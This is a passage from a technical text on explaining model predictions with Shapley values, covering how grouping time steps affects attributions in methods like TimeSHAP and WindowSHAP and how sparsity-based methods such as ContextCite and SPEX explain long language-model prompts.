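### How grouping changes a Shapley value

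A group's attribution can differ from the sum of its members' separate attributions. Take the model f = 6x₁x₂x₃, explained at (1, 1, 1) against a background of zeros. The output is 6 if all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so each input gets 2. If x₁ and x₂ are grouped, the output of 6 requires both the pair and x₃, so each gets 3. The pair's attribution is 3 instead of 4, and x₃'s rises from 2 to 3, although the model and data have not changed.

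This happens because the Shapley value divides each joint term equally among the players in it, and grouping reduces the number of players from three to two. When a joint term has only two inputs, a group gets the whole term if it contains both and half if it contains one, the same as if the inputs' separate shares were added up. Computing Shapley values for groups therefore gives different results from adding up the values of individual inputs only when the model has joint effects of three or more inputs.

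The difference can be large for long series. In an earlier example, the output rose by 1 only if all 24 hourly readings were high, and each hour had a Shapley value of 0.042. Grouping the first 23 hours into one player raises the last hour's value to 0.5.

*Owen values* divide a group's attribution among its members. They average each input's contribution only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. In the three-input example, x₃ comes either first or last, so it completes the product in half of the orders and gets 3, while x₁ and x₂ get 1.5 each. The Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's Shapley value. Groups can also contain smaller groups, so software can start with large regions and divide only the important ones.

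Many time-series methods use a simpler rule and spread a window's attribution evenly over its time steps. The table shows the effect for four hourly readings and the model f = 6x₂x₃, again with all readings at 1 and a background of zeros.

| Windows | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour separate | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {1}, {2, 3}, {4} | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
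| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every row sums to 6 and contains no sampling error. In the second row, a boundary splits the pattern the model uses, and the two hours the model ignores get as much credit as the two that matter.

Window boundaries often cut patterns in this way. A k-hour pattern that starts at a random time crosses a boundary between w-hour windows with probability (k − 1)/w, if k is at most w. For a 6-hour pattern, that probability is 50% with 10-hour windows and 25% with 20-hour windows. However, in a 20-hour window, even an uncut pattern shares its attribution with 14 irrelevant hours.

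### TimeSHAP merges the distant past

Bento and colleagues designed TimeSHAP for bank histories in which only the most recent events usually matter. It merges older events into one player and keeps the recent ones separate. To find the dividing point, it first splits the history into the newest event and everything before it. With two players there are only four coalitions, so the attribution of the older part is exact:

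φ_old = ½ [ v(old) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(all) − v(recent) ]

If the absolute value of φ_old is below a chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP merges the older part. Otherwise it moves one more event to the recent part and repeats the test. A history that ends up with 14 players takes 13 tests. Two of the four model outputs are the same in every test, so the 13 tests need only 28 outputs. TimeSHAP then applies KernelSHAP to the remaining players.

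Bento and colleagues tested this on 1,000 histories that contained a fraud alert. They sampled up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation and measured the relative standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs. KernelSHAP can list every coalition within this limit if a history has fewer than about 15 players.

| Tolerance | Median players | Longest history | Exactly computable | Relative standard deviation |
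|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025 as a compromise between stability and detail. Without merging, the median history has 139 players, and the budget of 32,000 coalitions provides about 230 per player. Merging reduces the median history to 14 players and 16,384 coalitions, so KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them. This is a more relevant benefit than the one they cite, that 32,000 is a tiny fraction of the 2¹³⁹ coalitions available without merging, because that fraction has little effect on the error.

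The lower deviation may overstate the improvement for the events that matter. Most old events have attributions close to zero, which inflate the deviation. Merging these events removes many of the inflated values from the average, so the average could fall even if the attributions of recent events were as noisy as before. A fairer test would compare the deviation for the same recent events with and without merging.

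Long histories also remain a problem. Exactly computed attributions shouldn't vary between runs, so if the average of 0.98 includes the 58% of histories with exact values, the other 42% average about 2.35, which is higher than the overall figure without merging. The longest history still had 1,130 players, which left 28 sampled coalitions per player.

TimeSHAP can also merge old events that matter, because its test measures only their net effect. If one old event raises the fraud score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their combined attribution is about zero and TimeSHAP merges both. The risk seems acceptable in this application, where the newest event contributed 0.28 on average, the four before it between 0.03 and 0.13 each, and earlier events about zero. But a considerable number of histories had influential events between 5 and 20 steps back, which a fixed cut-off after five events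 would have missed.

Grouping events can produce a useful explanation. In one history of 286 events, TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277 and gave an attribution of 0.48 to an event four steps before the current transaction, which itself received almost none. Someone had changed the account's settings, logged in and then moved money, a sequence that fraud analysts recognise as typical of a stolen account.

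To attribute a prediction to individual cells (one variable at one event), TimeSHAP first finds the most important events and variables. It keeps the cells where they intersect as separate players and groups the rest. For example, with 60 events and 10 variables, two important events and three important variables leave 13 players instead of 600. This assumes that an important cell belongs to both an important event and an important variable. The assumption fails for a cell worth +0.2 if the variable's other cells add up to −0.2, because the variable's total is then zero.

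### WindowSHAP groups hours anywhere in the record

In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2023) object to TimeSHAP's assumption that the earliest steps matter least. A model that detects anomalies may depend on something in the middle of a series, and a hospital patient's condition on admission may matter for days. The objection is fair, but TimeSHAP checks the assumption for each history. If an early event has a large net effect, the importance of the older part stays above the tolerance and TimeSHAP merges fewer steps. The computation then usually takes longer, but TimeSHAP misses the event only if other events cancel its effect.

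WindowSHAP instead cuts each variable's series into windows, wherever the important hours lie, and comes in three versions:

- The *stationary* version uses windows of equal length.
- The *sliding* version moves one window along the series. At each position, every variable has two players, the hours inside the window and the hours outside it. An hour's attribution is its average share over all the windows that contain it.
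- The *dynamic* version starts with the whole series as one window and halves every window whose attribution exceeds a threshold. It stops when none does or when it reaches a maximum number of windows.

Nayebi and colleagues measured computing time and memory use on brain-injury patients' records, which had 62 variables over 120 hours, the same dimensions as the hospital record used here. KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory. Grouping the hours into stationary ten-hour windows cut processor time by 80%.

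A tenfold reduction in players made the calculation only about five times faster, although they describe the savings as exponential. This speedup is what one would expect from the SHAP package's default budget, which falls by only 79%, from 16,928 coalitions to 3,536, because 2,048 of them do not depend on the number of players. Even with a single window per variable, the default budget would be 2,172 coalitions, so wider windows could never reduce it by more than 87%. The tenfold reduction in players also raises the number of coalitions per player from 2.3 to 4.8, which should reduce the sampling error but not eliminate it.

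To judge quality, they altered the time steps that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's error grew. They did this for 50 cases from each of three data sets:

- For the brain-injury records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP performed about equally well, and both did better than KernelSHAP.
- For bedside monitoring data with 8 variables and 360 steps, altering the steps that WindowSHAP selected raised the error more than twice as much as with the other methods.
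- For intensive-care records from MIMIC-III with 26 variables and 48 hours, KernelSHAP scored slightly better than WindowSHAP on one of two measures.

KernelSHAP's one success came on the smallest records, which have 1,248 cells, compared with 2,880 and 7,440 in the other two data sets. Its default budget allows more sampled coalitions per cell on smaller records, so part of WindowSHAP's advantage on the other data may come from KernelSHAP's sampling error. A larger budget would have tested this. Nayebi and colleagues also searched for the best settings for each data set, choosing stationary windows of 20, 14 and 5 steps, while KernelSHAP had no settings to tune.

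Another argument for grouping is that neighbouring hours often receive large attributions of opposite sign, which cancel within a window and show that it is unimportant. This holds when the opposite signs are sampling noise, as they often will be with so few coalitions, but not when both effects are real. If low blood pressure in the morning raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.2 and a recovery at noon lowers it by 0.2, a window containing both gets an attribution of zero and the doctor sees neither effect. The dynamic version would never split that window, because it only splits windows whose attribution exceeds a threshold.

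The threshold also means something different for each patient. A value of 0.01 is small if the patient's attributions sum to 0.8 and large if they sum to 0.03. Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest basing the threshold on the model's output. They also note that their windows are the same length for every variable, although heart rate changes much faster than most laboratory results.

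### TSHAP compares one window with everything else

Le Nguyen and Ifrim's TSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using only two players at a time. It slides a window along a single series and treats the time steps inside the window as one player and all the others as the second. It computes the window's attribution with the same four-output formula that TimeSHAP uses for the older part of a history. It then divides each window's attribution by the window's length and gives each time step the average of these values over all windows that contain it.

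The computation is fast. In a 200-step series, a 20-step window that moves 5 steps at a time has 37 positions. Each position needs two model outputs of its own, and all positions share two more, so each background series needs only 76 model calls.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim call the result exact, which is true of each two-player game but not of the final attributions. For f = 6x₂x₃ and two-hour windows, the windows {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} receive 3, 6 and 3, and the four hours then get 1.5, 2.25, 2.25 and 1.5. These add up to 7.5, although the prediction exceeds the background prediction by only 6, so TSHAP's attributions are not additive. If the output rises by 1 only when all 24 readings are high, two-hour windows give each hour 0.25, for a total of 6 instead of 1. The attributions can still be used to rank the hours.

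In the example, credit also spreads to hours that the model ignores. A variant called TSHAP ROI, for "regions of interest", is meant to correct this. It selects windows whose attribution is more than a tenth of the largest, joins neighbouring ones into regions, and recalculates the attribution of each region as a single player. All other time steps get zero.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared the methods on artificial series of 200 steps that are flat except for two short waves. They wrote a model that adds the frequencies of the two waves and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold, so they could specify which steps should receive credit. In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity between a method's attributions and the specified ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Precision is the share of credited steps that deserve credit in that direction, and recall is the share of relevant steps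 found. The times are for 30 series.

| Method | Similarity | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, windows | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 6 s |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 6 s |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9 s |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 534 s |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 56 s |
| Replacing one segment at a time | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.4 s |

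The region variant removed most of the misplaced credit but missed more relevant steps. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the attributions, so this test could not detect the loss of additivity. In the last row, replacing one of ten segments at a time, without computing Shapley values, matched stationary WindowSHAP in less than a thousandth of the time. The model in this test only adds two numbers and applies a threshold, so the result may not hold for networks with more complicated joint effects.

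The choice of background mattered more than the choice between most of these methods. TSHAP's similarity to the correct attributions was 0.906 with the training series as background, 0.708 with their average and −0.174 with zeros. It was highest, at 0.911, with a series constructed to lie near the model's threshold. Le Nguyen and Ifrim had defined the correct attributions relative to that threshold, so a background near it was bound to score well. With an all-zero background, the attributions instead explain how the model's output differs from its output for a series of zeros, and the low score doesn't mean that they explain this badly.

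On five real data sets, TSHAP's window version had the best average score on a test that replaces the highest-ranked time steps and measures how much the predicted probability changes. It scored 0.213, compared with 0.194 for sliding WindowSHAP and 0.027 for random attributions. Computing all the TSHAP explanations took seven minutes, while stationary WindowSHAP took more than five hours.

The scores for individual data sets are much less convincing. On spectra of wine, random attributions scored 0.154, higher than five of the nine methods, including TSHAP's window version at 0.059. On pedestrian counts from a street in Chinatown, the window version scored 0.230 and the region version 0.008. The test replaces important steps with zeros, although Le Nguyen and Ifrim had themselves shown that classifiers often treat an all-zero series as strong evidence for one class.

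### Equal windows usually do as well as detected boundaries

If a misplaced boundary can spoil an explanation, an algorithm that finds natural breaks in the series should help. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared equal-length segments with those produced by seven such algorithms. Some detect changes in the average or distribution, and others detect repeated shapes. The tests covered four kinds of classifier and five data sets, with series of 150 to 4,767 steps.

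One study found that the number of segments affected explanation quality more than the method used to place the boundaries. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the alternatives and required no extra computation.

Boundaries may still matter. On most of the data sets, the algorithms produced segments of nearly equal length, so the comparison was often between similar groupings. The algorithms also place boundaries based only on the series, not the model. They may put a boundary at a sudden rise in temperature, for example, but if the model responds to the rise itself, that boundary splits the evidence between two segments.

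The segments differed most on brightness measurements of stars from NASA's Kepler mission, the longest series in the study. Three algorithms produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. With one neural network and a background of zeros, these algorithms did worse than the others when the test replaced important steps with random noise. They did better when it replaced the steps with the overall average. The best grouping therefore depended on how the researchers measured quality.

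Papadeas and colleagues also examined how to convert a segment's attribution into attributions for single steps. Some earlier work gave every step the full attribution of its segment. If a ten-hour segment gets 0.2 and a one-hour segment gets 0.1, each hour of the long segment then ranks above the short one, and the hourly values sum to 2.1 instead of 0.3. Dividing each attribution by segment length gives hourly values of 0.02 and 0.1, which preserves additivity and reverses the ranking. Dividing by length improved the test scores in most cases, especially for uneven segments. The ranking stays the same when all segments have equal length.

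Replacing removed segments with zeros or with the average training series usually gave similar results. When the results differed clearly, the average usually did better. Using a set of random training series improved the results slightly further but took much more computation. For one classifier of hand movements, the average scored better on a test that inserts values from another class, while zeros scored better on a test that inserts noise and averages. In the second test, the classifier's accuracy fell at first and then rose again as more of the series was corrupted, which suggests that the test was unreliable for that model.

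### Groups based on related variables or learned patterns

The methods so far group time steps, but a model may also respond to several variables that change together. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore groups both variables and time steps into players. It first groups variables that are statistically dependent on each other in the training data, including in nonlinear ways. For each group, it then splits the explained series at points where the distribution of values changes. A player is one group of variables during one segment, such as two neighbouring electrocardiogram leads over three seconds. This grouping reduced recordings with 12 leads and 1,000 time steps from 12,000 cells to about 32 players.

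GroupSegment-SHAP was tested against other methods by masking the cells that each explanation ranked as most important and measuring how much the model's error grew. It had the highest score on all four data sets, which covered human movement, electrical transformers, heart recordings and share prices. On the transformer data it scored 26.5, compared with 24.4 for TSHAP, 17.3 for WindowSHAP, 14.9 for TimeSHAP and 10.3 for KernelSHAP.

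The gap between GroupSegment-SHAP and KernelSHAP is probably misleading. Kim and Park gave all methods the same nominal budget, but at the highest setting KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds per explanation and GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.473. According to their cost analysis, GroupSegment-SHAP multiplies the budget by the number of players, so KernelSHAP probably used far fewer model outputs. The masking test may also favour grouped explanations. They give every cell in a block the same rank, so the test removes whole blocks. With cell-by-cell explanations, it removes scattered cells, whose values a network can often recover from their neighbours.

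An experiment on the transformer data separates the effects of the two kinds of grouping. A higher score means masking the selected cells reduced the model's performance more.

| | Detected time segments | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent variables grouped | 25.9 | 23.3 |
| Each variable separate | 18.2 | 20.8 |

Grouping the variables helped in both columns. Detecting the time segments helped only when the variables were also grouped. Otherwise it did worse than fixed windows, perhaps because a single noisy variable gives the algorithm too little information to find meaningful breaks. Papadeas and colleagues similarly found that elaborate segmentation often brings no benefit.

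Kim and Park also created artificial data in which they knew which variables and hours determined the output. The cells selected by GroupSegment-SHAP had an average Jaccard index of 0.40 with the correct cells, compared with 0.32 for the next-best method and about 0.08 for TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP. They point out that the test may favour their method because the correct cells consisted of groups of variables over segments of time.

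The grouping of variables stays the same for all cases, although relations between variables can change. Blood pressure and heart rate may move together in most patients but not in those who receive a particular drug. Recalculating the groups within each segment raised the Jaccard index only from 0.531 to 0.545 on data designed to contain such changes. This gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and the recalculation took 1.7 times as long.

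*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShapeX, a method that chooses boundaries by looking for patterns that distinguish the classes. These patterns, called *shapelets*, include the sharp spike that each heartbeat produces in an electrocardiogram. A network first learns a small set of shapelets from labelled training series. For a new series, ShapeX marks the stretches that resemble each shapelet and treats them as players. It replaces a removed stretch with a straight line between its two ends, which avoids the sudden jumps that a fixed background value would create.

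Huang and colleagues argue that equal windows can split a meaningful pattern or combine it with unrelated data, as in the second row of the four-hour example. When they replaced ShapeX's learned segments with equal ones on two data sets, the explanations became clearly worse. ShapeX uses class labels to find boundaries, unlike the algorithms Papadeas and colleagues compared, which may explain why the two papers appear to conflict.

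On electrocardiograms in which experts had marked the important parts, ShapeX matched the marks better than the other methods. Its score, which combines precision and recall at all cut-offs, was 0.723, compared with 0.660 for the next best. It is less clear that this shows what the classifier used, because ShapeX learns its shapelets from the true class labels, not the classifier's outputs. When Huang and colleagues skipped the Shapley calculation and used similarity to the shapelets as the explanation, the score was still 0.698. The full method's score also hardly changed across three kinds of neural network, ranging from 0.720 to 0.723. They interpret this as robustness, but an explanation that depended mostly on the data and little on the network would produce the same result.

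Another experiment provides better evidence because it runs the classifier. On more than 100 public data sets, Huang and colleagues removed the time steps that each explanation rated least important. The classifier's performance fell most slowly on average with ShapeX, so the remaining steps contained much of what the classifier needed.

ShapeX also departs from the Shapley formula to reduce computing time, using only coalitions of segments that are connected to each other in time. It can therefore miss joint effects between distant parts of a series. Users have to choose the number and length of the shapelets and the similarity threshold, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that good values may differ between data sets.

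Even the best number of groups can vary within one data set. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with many small segments and repeatedly merges neighbours. It scores segments using the model's gradients, so it does not work on a model that returns only predictions. The final number of segments varied from day to day in the Chinatown pedestrian counts but was almost always the same for outlines of hands. The method's explanations were more faithful than those of three LIME-based methods on all 12 data sets tested, but the merging procedure uses the same measure of faithfulness as the test, which gives it an advantage.

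Tran and colleagues also criticise LIMESegment, a version of LIME that cut their series into only three segments. Three segments allow only eight different versions of the series, so a sample of 100 consists mostly of duplicates. The eight outputs cover every coalition and are more than enough to fit three attributions and a constant, although Tran and colleagues consider them too little data for the regression. The actual problem is the loss of detail, because all the steps in a third of the series may receive the same attribution.

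### How much instability grouping removes

Grouping reduces repeat-run instability, and with a dozen or so players it can eliminate the part caused by sampling coalitions. But the choice of groups can change the explanation just as much. In the four-hour example, moving the boundaries by one hour changes the attribution of hour 1 from 1.5 to 0. Neither result varies between runs, so repeating the explanation with new random seeds would not reveal the problem. Two hospitals could use the same model and ten-hour windows, one counting from admission and the other from midnight, and get different explanations for the same patient.

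Grouping inputs into time windows still has one advantage over treating them as 7,440 separate players. A hospital can report its window boundaries, and an auditor can reproduce the explanation or try other boundaries. With 7,440 players, the expected sampling noise can make the ranking meaningless.

Methods that adapt the boundaries to each case lose part of this advantage. Dynamic WindowSHAP splits a window if its attribution, as estimated by KernelSHAP, exceeds a threshold. When the true value is close to the threshold, sampling error can decide whether the split happens, so two runs can have different players. GroupSegment-SHAP accepts a boundary if the change in the data is larger than in most of 50 random shuffles, so a borderline boundary can appear with one seed and disappear with another. TimeSHAP's dividing point does not have this problem, because its two-player attributions are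 exact for a fixed background.

Adaptive boundaries can also make attributions more sensitive to small input changes, because a slightly different temperature reading may create or remove a boundary and change the attribution of every hour in the segment. When Kim and Park varied the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 steps, their masking score stayed between 26.5 and 28.9. They describe this as low sensitivity, but the range is about as large as their method's lead over TSHAP on the same data. A similar score also doesn't show that the attributions stayed the same, since masking different sets of cells can damage the predictions equally.

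A more direct check is to move the boundaries and compare the attributions. For the hospital record, twelve ten-hour windows covering all variables have 4,096 coalitions. Shifting the boundaries by five hours creates 13 windows, with a short one at each end, and 8,192 coalitions. With 100 background rows, evaluating all the coalitions in both versions takes about 20 minutes, less than the default run on the ungrouped record. Hours whose attributions change a lot between the two versions are probably close to a pattern that one of the boundaries cuts. The average of the two versions is also additive, because each version covers the whole record exactly once. In the four-hour example, averaging the second and third rows of the table gives 0.75, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which ranks the hours correctly and sums to 6.

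## Explaining long texts by assuming that few inputs matter

A prompt to a large language model can hold thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and every coalition requires a full run of the model. At one second per run, testing 100 coalitions per word would take more than a day for a text of 1,000 words. Grouping words into sentences saves runs by reducing the number of players. Another way to save runs is to assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few players, or a few combinations of them, noticeably affect the output.

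### Why sparsity lowers the budget

Suppose one of 1,000 sentences determines a model's answer, and the answer changes whenever that sentence is missing. Removing one sentence at a time could take 1,000 calls to find it. Removing a new random half of the sentences in each call is much faster. If the answer changes, the important sentence is among those removed, and otherwise it is among those kept, so each call rules out about half of the remaining candidates. After 10 calls, about one wrong candidate remains on average, and after 20 there is almost certainly none.

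If k of the d players are important, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to k · log d. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, k · ln d is about 69, while an ordinary linear regression needs at least 1,001 coalitions to determine 1,000 attributions and a constant term. Doubling the length of the text raises k · ln d only to about 76. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the actual number of calls may be several times larger.

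*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) takes this rule from the theory of Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The rule requires the output to be close to a linear function of the players, and the important attributions to stand out from that function's error. The coalitions must also keep or remove each player independently, for example with probability one half, so that the regression can tell the players apart.

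The Shapley estimators described earlier need a number of model calls that grows at least in proportion to d, because they estimate every attribution. Lasso needs fewer calls because it doesn't estimate the small ones. LIME's feature selection is still unstable with Lasso, since two players with nearly equal effects can change order between runs.

### Few words or few combinations

A text can have few important words but many important combinations of them. If the output depends in some arbitrary way on 10 of 1,000 words, those 10 words form 1,024 combinations, all of which could matter. If the output is instead a sum over all 1,000 words, the words have no joint effects, but none of them can be left out.

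*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why combinations of words matter. In a simplified version, a sentiment model gives the sentence a score of +1. Removing only "never" or only "fails" changes the score to −1, but removing both leaves it at +1. Each word still has a Shapley value of zero, because adding it before the other lowers the score by 2 and adding it after the other raises it by 2. A single joint term describes this model completely, but a method that fits only individual effects cannot find it.

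### ContextCite: 32 calls for a hundred sentences

ContextCite assumes that few individual inputs matter. It explains which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a particular statement, usually treating each sentence as one input. It removes each sentence with probability one half and computes the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. It repeats this for different random subsets of sentences, then fits a Lasso regression to the log-odds of these probabilities.

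ContextCite weights all coalitions equally, so it is close to LIME with a very wide kernel. Its attributions therefore approximate Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values, though the penalty shrinks them towards zero.

In one example, a text about the weather in Antarctica had 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 coalitions. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. For k = 2, k · ln d is only about 9, well below the 32 calls used. The Wikipedia articles in one of the question-answering datasets were longer on average, at 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

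To check whether sparsity is common, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Even long texts usually had few relevant sentences. Because this leave-one-out test removes only one sentence at a time, it misses evidence repeated across sentences.

They then compared ContextCite with other methods on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using the language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. With 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, which needs a call for every sentence. It also outperformed a gradient-based method, which scores each sentence by how strongly the statement's probability responds to small changes in the numbers representing that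 sentence's words.

The gradient method takes far less computation, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the model's internals. Another method that takes little computation adds up the network's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so users would first have to check that it works for their model.

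The sentences ContextCite found were also more influential than those KernelSHAP found, especially with few calls. This is probably because KernelSHAP uses many of its calls on texts that are almost complete or almost empty. But the test measures the effect of removing sentences, so it doesn't show which method estimates its own target more accurately.

A stronger test uses *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's response, because the true cause of the response is then known. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of cases. But two of the test sets had only about 20 cases each, and a successful injection is an ideal case for assuming that few inputs matter, since one sentence controls the response.

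Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that an explanation takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the calls can run in parallel and be reused to explain other statements in the same response. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, partly by substituting a smaller model, but finds that smaller models give less faithful attributions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's regression to single tokens.

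### SPEX: finding combinations without listing them

A text of 1,000 words contains about 8 trillion groups of up to five words. The main obstacle is the regression, which would need a column for each group. The number of model calls is a smaller obstacle, because k · ln d is only about 3,000 if 100 of these groups matter.

SPEX gets around this by choosing coalitions whose outputs reveal the important groups directly. Like OddSHAP, it writes the output as a sum of terms that change sign each time one of their members is removed. It then finds the large terms in three steps:

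1. It evaluates 256 coalitions chosen in a random algebraic pattern. A Fourier transform of the outputs sorts all terms into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. If few terms are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the pattern with certain words switched between kept and removed. A term changes sign if an odd number of its members switch, so the sign changes in a bin show which words belong to its large term. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair damaged messages, determines which words to switch, so that SPEX can tolerate some noise from the small terms.
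3. It subtracts each term it has found from the other bins. This may leave another large term alone in its bin, so SPEX repeats the search.

For a text of 1,000 words, SPEX uses three patterns with 56 versions of each, and each version takes 256 calls, for a total of 3 · 256 · 56 = 43,008 calls. At one second per call, that takes about 12 hours, compared with 32 seconds for ContextCite.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a small language model, with 20 film reviews in each length group. The table shows each explanation's R², the measure of fit used earlier, on random coalitions.

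| Words | Model calls, thousands | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16–22 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 22–28 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 31–35 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 512–1,013 | 39–43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The perfect score in the first row is expected, because texts of up to 14 words have fewer coalitions than the budget. SPEX's lead over LIME then shrinks from 0.26 to 0.12 as the reviews get longer. SPEX also finds fewer terms in long reviews, about 82 in the last row compared with 150 for 32 to 63 words. The worse fit suggests that SPEX misses some of the weaker combinations, though long reviews may also depend on fewer of them. The last two rows may overstate the length that SPEX can handle, because DistilBERT normally accepts at most 512 tokens.

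The fit was worse on harder tasks. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX had an R² of 0.55 and LIME 0.46. On another dataset, where the inputs were 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX had an R² of 0.63 and LIME 0.53.

KernelSHAP can get negative scores even if it estimates word-level Shapley values well. Shapley values add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text, so when half the words are missing, they predict an output about halfway between the two. If the real average output for such texts is three standard deviations from that prediction, R² is −8 even if the explanation predicts every difference between coalitions correctly. Kang and colleagues also note that Shapley values are not designed for this kind of prediction. Sampling error may lower the scores further, since 43,000 coalitions are fewer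 than 30 per word for a 1,500-word text.

SPEX can itself produce word-level Shapley values without further model calls. If F(T) is the coefficient of the term for group T, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = −2 · Σ F(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members. These values are only as good as the list of terms, and any important group that SPEX misses makes them wrong.

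### ProxySPEX: fewer calls if combinations build on each other

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a group of words has a large joint effect, smaller groups within it usually have large effects too. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, also assumes this pattern, which reduces the number of model calls. It fits boosted trees to the outputs for random coalitions, because boosted trees add one input at a time and so are good at finding such patterns. It then converts the trees into the same kind of terms that SPEX uses and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the complete list.

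The evidence for this assumption comes from 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each large term, Butler and colleagues removed one member at a time and checked whether the remaining group was also on the list of large terms. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. Including single words makes this figure weaker evidence, because removing the only member of a one-word group leaves the empty group. A list of only single words and the constant term, which represents the empty group, would therefore score 100% without containing any combinations. Stricter measures in the paper also support the assumption, although the score on the strictest falls somewhat as the list gets longer.

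For a text of d words, ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times d · log₂ d calls to the model, which is 4,096 to 16,384 calls for 256 words. The number of calls grows slightly faster than the length of the text because Butler and colleagues assume that the number of important terms, k, is proportional to d. When k stays small, k · log d calls are enough, which is far fewer.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for equally accurate explanations. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. It reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than Lasso, and the difference grew with the number of calls. SPEX often did worse than Lasso when there were few calls, so looking for combinations of inputs only helps with enough calls.

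The trees can fail when inputs matter only in combination. In the simplified film review, neither "never" nor "fails" has any average effect alone, so for a tree that chooses one split at a time, splitting on either word first does not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions with ten groups of five inputs and no effects from smaller groups. In OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues use ProxySPEX only to choose the joint terms.

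### How sparse are language models?

Several papers from 2026 report that language models depend on few combinations of inputs. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of combinations were enough to reproduce a model's outputs on masked prompts almost exactly. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and datasets.

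A small percentage of the combinations can still be a large number. With 10 players, 3% of the 1,024 combinations is about 31, but with 30 players, 3% is about 32 million. The first paper compares outputs for all possible masked versions of a prompt, which is feasible only with few players, so its result does not show that a 1,000-word text has a short list of important combinations.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions that mathematically imply sparsity. The model must not rely on joint effects of very many inputs, additional inputs must on average strengthen the evidence for the prediction, and the output must not drop too quickly as inputs are removed. These conditions seem plausible for many prompts, but a sentence that reverses the meaning of an earlier one makes the second less likely to hold.

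*RoPE-LIME* (2026) tries to reduce the number of calls by varying only between √m and 4√m of the m features in each sample. It reports stable performance across input sizes, but its size groups run from two or three features to "12+", with at most 100 samples each. These inputs are much smaller than a prompt with thousands of tokens.

### Repeated evidence and many weak cues

Sparse methods can fail completely when a text repeats the same fact. Suppose ten sentences each state the answer to a question, and the model answers correctly as long as its input includes at least one of them. Each coalition that ContextCite samples has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten. With 32 coalitions, there is a 97% chance that this never happens, in which case the output stays the same and ContextCite gives all ten sentences an attribution of zero. Shapley values would divide the effect equally among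 the sentences, as in the earlier example of 24 hours of fever.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail in such cases. They suggest setting aside a few coalitions and checking whether the attributions predict the outputs for those coalitions. This check works if two sentences state the same fact, because a quarter of coalitions remove both. If ten sentences state it, the output would almost certainly not change for any of the coalitions set aside either, so attributions of zero would seem to fit perfectly. Treating all ten sentences as a single player would reveal the effect, but the user would have to know that they say the same thing.

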